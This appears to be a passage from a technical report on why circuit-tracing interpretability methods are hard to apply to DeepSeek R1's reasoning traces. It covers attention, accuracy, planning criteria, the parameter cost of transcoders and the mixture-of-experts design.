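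A deeper problem is that the method does not explain attention. It records which earlier tokens the model attended to and holds that pattern fixed, so that the remaining calculations become simple sums. The circuit can then show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to those tokens. Evaluators of long traces often want to know why, because the result may depend on which calculation the model goes back to, such as when R1 has written both 720 and 240.

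Another obstacle is accuracy, because a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour exactly only when researchers add correction terms for each prompt. When all the MLPs in an 18-layer model were replaced with a related kind of transcoder, without corrections, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of the prompts. If that rate applied independently to every token, the replacement would match ten tokens in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Barez and colleagues report in their survey that the match is worse for complex reasoning and arithmetic than for facts and grammar.

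Nainani and colleagues' criteria are hard to apply to R1 for a different reason. They label a case "can't say" if the future token already appears in the prompt, because the model may be copying it. R1 keeps returning to an interim answer in its traces, so once it has written 720, almost any sign of a plan to write 720 again would count as "can't say".

Researchers could trace only the few points that matter. They could first use resampling to identify a sentence, such as the proposal to convert to decimal, and then trace a circuit to look for what made the model start that sentence. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a compatible approach: tracing back from a direction that represents an action, such as refusing a request, instead of from a single token. They note that little research has tried this. A direction for "change the method" would be a natural candidate.

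### The cost of R1's size

Even a single circuit would be expensive to compute for R1. The most thorough version of the method uses cross-layer transcoders, in which features from one layer help to predict the MLP outputs of every later layer. For a model with L layers and activations of d numbers, and with e times as many features as numbers in each layer, the transcoders have about

N = (e · d² / 2) · (L² + 3L)

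parameters. R1 has 61 layers and activations of 7,168 numbers. With e at 32, N is about 3.2 trillion, almost five times the size of R1 itself. Training such a set for Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. The simpler transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used, one for each layer, would need about 200 billion parameters for R1 at the same setting.

R1's mixture-of-experts design also makes it harder to study. In most layers, R1 selects 8 of 256 specialised experts for each token, so an average expert handles about 3% of tokens. The selection changes from token to token, so researchers need the whole network to be available. A transcoder for such a layer has to imitate many different combinations of experts and would probably need more features and more training text than one for an ordinary MLP. Researchers would also have to explain how the model selected the experts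 or hold the selection fixed, as they do with attention. The Qwen-3 models in the planning study don't use a mixture of experts.

Few public tools exist even for ordinary models of moderate size. Barez and colleagues list Google's autoencoders for its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models as the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters. They list only a handful of studies that use cross-layer transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen point to research from late 2025 that traces circuits through a model's own neurons, without training transcoders. This could remove much of the upfront work for a model like R1, but each circuit would still explain only one prediction.
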